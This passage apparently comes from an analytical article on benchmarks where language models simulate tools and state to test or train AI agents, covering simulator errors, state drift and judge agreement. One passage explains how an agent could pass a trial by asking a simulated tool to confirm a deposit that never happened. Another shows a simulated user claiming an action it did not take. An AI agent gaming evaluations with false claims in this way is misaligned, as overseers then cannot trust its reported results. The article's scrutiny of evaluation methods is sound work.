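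The measure is harsh on updates that include the current time, which some tools write into a record and no model can predict from the code. GPT-5.4 got 19% of updates with three or more changes right, and 28% of its failures on them involved a time field of this kind. If Liu and colleagues had counted those failures as correct, its score would have risen to at most 42%, so most of the errors would remain.

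Some errors would make an agent fail unfairly. In one sample, a tool call submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them for having invalid latitudes, but one of the latitudes they flagged was 38.75, which is valid. A fourth labeled them duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. The tool's code has no rule that would reject them.

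### Silent state drift

Silent state drift is harder to find than an invented rejection, which is visible in the transcript. With drift, the tool response is correct but the state behind it is wrong. Suppose a simulated shop has 40 mugs and a customer buys 38. The model correctly replies that the order has gone through and records the payment, but doesn't reduce the stock. The agent later checks the stock, sees 40 mugs and sells ten more. Every response looks reasonable, but the final state contains an order the shop couldn't fill.

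In EnvSimBench, models often write the correct response to a call but get the state wrong. For four of the seven models, between 50% and 64% of the failures with three or more state changes came with exactly the right response. In the larger set, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the correct response to all 100 calls that made three changes, but never got the state right. In another sample, a user enters a one-time passcode, and the tool has to update five fields. Six models wrote the correct response, but three of them left the user unverified, so a later call that requires verification might wrongly fail.

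Liu and colleagues supplied the true state before every call, so they measured errors in single steps, not how errors build up. If a simulator's errors were independent, they would compound over successive updates, as an agent's do over dependent steps. With 99% accuracy per update, a simulator would get through 100 updates without a mistake only 37% of the time.

The models also had the tool's code. Most improvised worlds have no such code, so the model has to invent the rules as well as apply them. When the code exists, a builder can run it instead of using a model.

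### Predicting the responses of real environments

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests how well models predict the responses of real software and websites. Its 2,170 samples cover seven areas, including command lines, web search, programming and Android phones. Each sample contains an agent's history and next action, and the model predicts what the real environment returned. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real response and grades the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The comparison is less strict than EnvSimBench's, since a simulated timestamp only has to be plausible.

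A model that the Qwen team had trained for this purpose got the best overall score, 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. The lead is weak evidence that the Qwen model is better, because the team had trained it with rewards for the same five qualities that the benchmark scores. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five. The best score was about 70 for tool calls but only 38 for web search, where the model has to guess the content of pages that keep changing.

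These scores are averages of grades, so 58.7 doesn't mean that 58.7% of the responses were correct. The test grades only what the agent would see, so a model could predict the right confirmation message and still be wrong about what had changed.

The Qwen team is mainly interested in training agents, and it argues for simulated environments for their scale and control, "not for cost reduction". Its clearest success was in web search, where training a small agent on searches in invented worlds raised its score on a test with real searches from 34.0 to 50.3. Training with a live search engine raised it to 45.6. But on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in real applications, training with plain simulation lowered the agent's score from 32.4% to 31.5%. The score rose to 36.1% only when the simulator also received a summary of the hidden state and instructions on how to respond at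 each turn.

Those instructions put task information inside the world. In the search simulations, the model that writes the results has the answer the agent is looking for and must avoid revealing it. StuLife's room-booking system conflicts with the separation principle in a similar way, but ordinary code controls what the agent sees there.

### Proxy State-Based Evaluation

The payment company PayPal also has a model work out the state used for grading. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, call the method Proxy State-Based Evaluation and first described it in February. One of their examples works as follows:

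1. The scenario. A file describes a customer, Sarah, who wants white running shoes she can afford. She has $100, adds $200 at a time when her balance is too low, and doesn't want to buy anything yet. The only running shoes in the catalogue cost $139. The file also gives the expected final state, which is a balance of $300 and no purchases, and the expected behaviour of the agent.
2. The conversation. One model plays Sarah. The agent has an account tool and a shopping tool, and sends both of them requests in ordinary language.
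3. The tool response. Another model writes the response from the starting facts, the current inferred state and the agent's request.
4. The state tracker. After each tool call, a model reads the whole transcript so far and writes down the current state. It should change the balance only if the tool reported a successful deposit.
5. The judge. At the end, a model compares the last inferred state and the transcript with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal, and if not, whether the agent or the user was at fault.

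The tracker infers the state afresh from the transcript each time so that its earlier mistakes don't carry over. This only partly helps, because a tool response based on a wrong state stays in the transcript.

Scenarios need careful checking. In Sarah's scenario, the agent is expected to show her no shoes because they all cost more than her $100 balance. But after the deposit she has $300 and can afford the $139 pair. The rule may apply only before the deposit, but the published scenario doesn't make this clear, so a judge could fail an agent for helping her.

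### Is this final-state grading?

Chuang and colleagues say that their method preserves final-state evaluation. It does keep one of the main advantages, since the agent can reach the expected state by any sequence of calls. But write h for the transcript, z for the scenario, f for the state tracker and J for the judge. The score is then

J(f(h, z), h, z).

The scenario is the same in every trial of a task, so trials differ only in their transcripts. Grading the inferred state therefore amounts to grading the transcript, summarized as a database. In a coded world, the database can contradict the transcript. When a model infers the state, the tools read that state too, so any mistake in it becomes part of the simulated world.

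Suppose the agent never requests Sarah's deposit, but asks the account tool to "confirm that the balance is $300 after the $200 deposit". A coded tool would look up the balance and return $100. A model simulating the tool might reply that the balance is $300. The tracker would then record $300, which matches the expected state, and the judge could pass the trial.

A second judge checks for information that the simulated tools made up, but it might not flag this case. Chuang and colleagues define a tool hallucination as information that neither the starting facts nor the agent's request supports, and here the request contains the false balance. A careful simulator would still return $100. Chuang and colleagues don't report testing requests like this.

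A simulated user can claim to have done something it hasn't. In one successful trial that Jain and Sandhu examined, the user said "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now" but never called the tool that does it. That benchmark tracked the phone's state in code, which correctly recorded Airplane Mode as still on. A model that inferred the state from the conversation might have recorded it as off.

### PayPal's evidence

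Chuang and colleagues report over 90% agreement between their judges and human experts, based on 50 conversations and two experts. The detailed results show 94.7% agreement on invented information from tools, 94.7% on invented information from users, and 82.7% on whether the agent reached the goal. The headline figure may be the average of these three, 90.7%, but only the judgment about the goal decides the score.

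They describe these figures as the share of conversations on which both experts and the judge agreed, but 82.7% of 50 is not a whole number. Three raters produce 150 pairs of ratings over 50 conversations, and 124 of 150 is 82.7%. If they calculated it that way, all three agreed on only 37 conversations, or 74%.

People checked 50 of the state tracker's updates and found 92% correct. This looks far better than the results in EnvSimBench, but PayPal's example has a much simpler state, little more than a balance and a purchase history, and the tracker can read the tool's response before writing the new state.

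The evidence on rankings is stronger. The next table gives the share of goals that each of five agents reached on 51 test scenarios, with ten trials each. An OpenAI model played every supporting role in the original setup. The second setup used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and the third used it for every supporting role.

| Agent | Original | Gemini as judge | Gemini in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
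| GPT-5, high effort | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, further trained | 77.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |

The models ranked in the same order in all three setups, and Gemini did not favour itself as the judge. But scores were 5 to 12 points lower in the second setup, and the trained Qwen model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 1 to 9 points. A reported success rate of 86% would therefore depend on which model was the judge.

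The judge attributed failure to the simulated user in 3.6% of trials with the default "power user", 5.1% with a confused user and 5.5% with an ambiguous one. These rates count only mistakes that made the trial fail, which partly explains why they are much lower than Jain and Sandhu's 24.4%. The power user states every requirement at the start, which τ-bench's instructions tell users not to do. Choosing this user makes it easier to attribute failures to the agent, but also makes the test easier.

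### When improvised worlds are good enough

Developers who use a language model to simulate the world argue mainly that this takes less work than coding one. Chuang and colleagues cite AppWorld, a coded simulation of apps and their users, which took 14 months to build and has about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 automated tests. With their method, a company can test an agent on tools that its engineers haven't finished, and can change the world by editing a scenario. The objection is that errors in the simulated world lead to errors in the score. An agent can fail because a simulated tool enforced a rule that doesn't exist, or pass because a tool reported something that never happened.

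Cost matters most in training and early development. Developers can test a trained agent in real software afterwards, as the Qwen team did, so mistakes in the simulation need not distort the final measurement. A product team checking whether one version of its agent is much better than another can also tolerate some errors if they affect both versions about equally.

The objection is stronger when the published result comes from the simulation itself. If a leaderboard's top models are two points apart, a 10-point change due to the judge could alter their ranking. Long trials give the state more time to drift, and tests for harmful side effects depend on small record changes that simulating models tend to leave out. A coded world is worth building for these purposes.

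Coding a simulated world may also be getting easier, because language models can write the code instead of generating the world's responses during each trial. Liu and colleagues took their 167 environments from EnvScaler, a system that generates such programs automatically. *MCP-Persona* (2026) simulates personal applications in code, gives the simulated tools and the real ones the same starting state, and checks the simulated tools against the real ones. Generated code can contain mistakes too, but a builder can correct a mistake once for all later trials. Code works less well for simulating a customer's side of a conversation, which is hard to write as a program.
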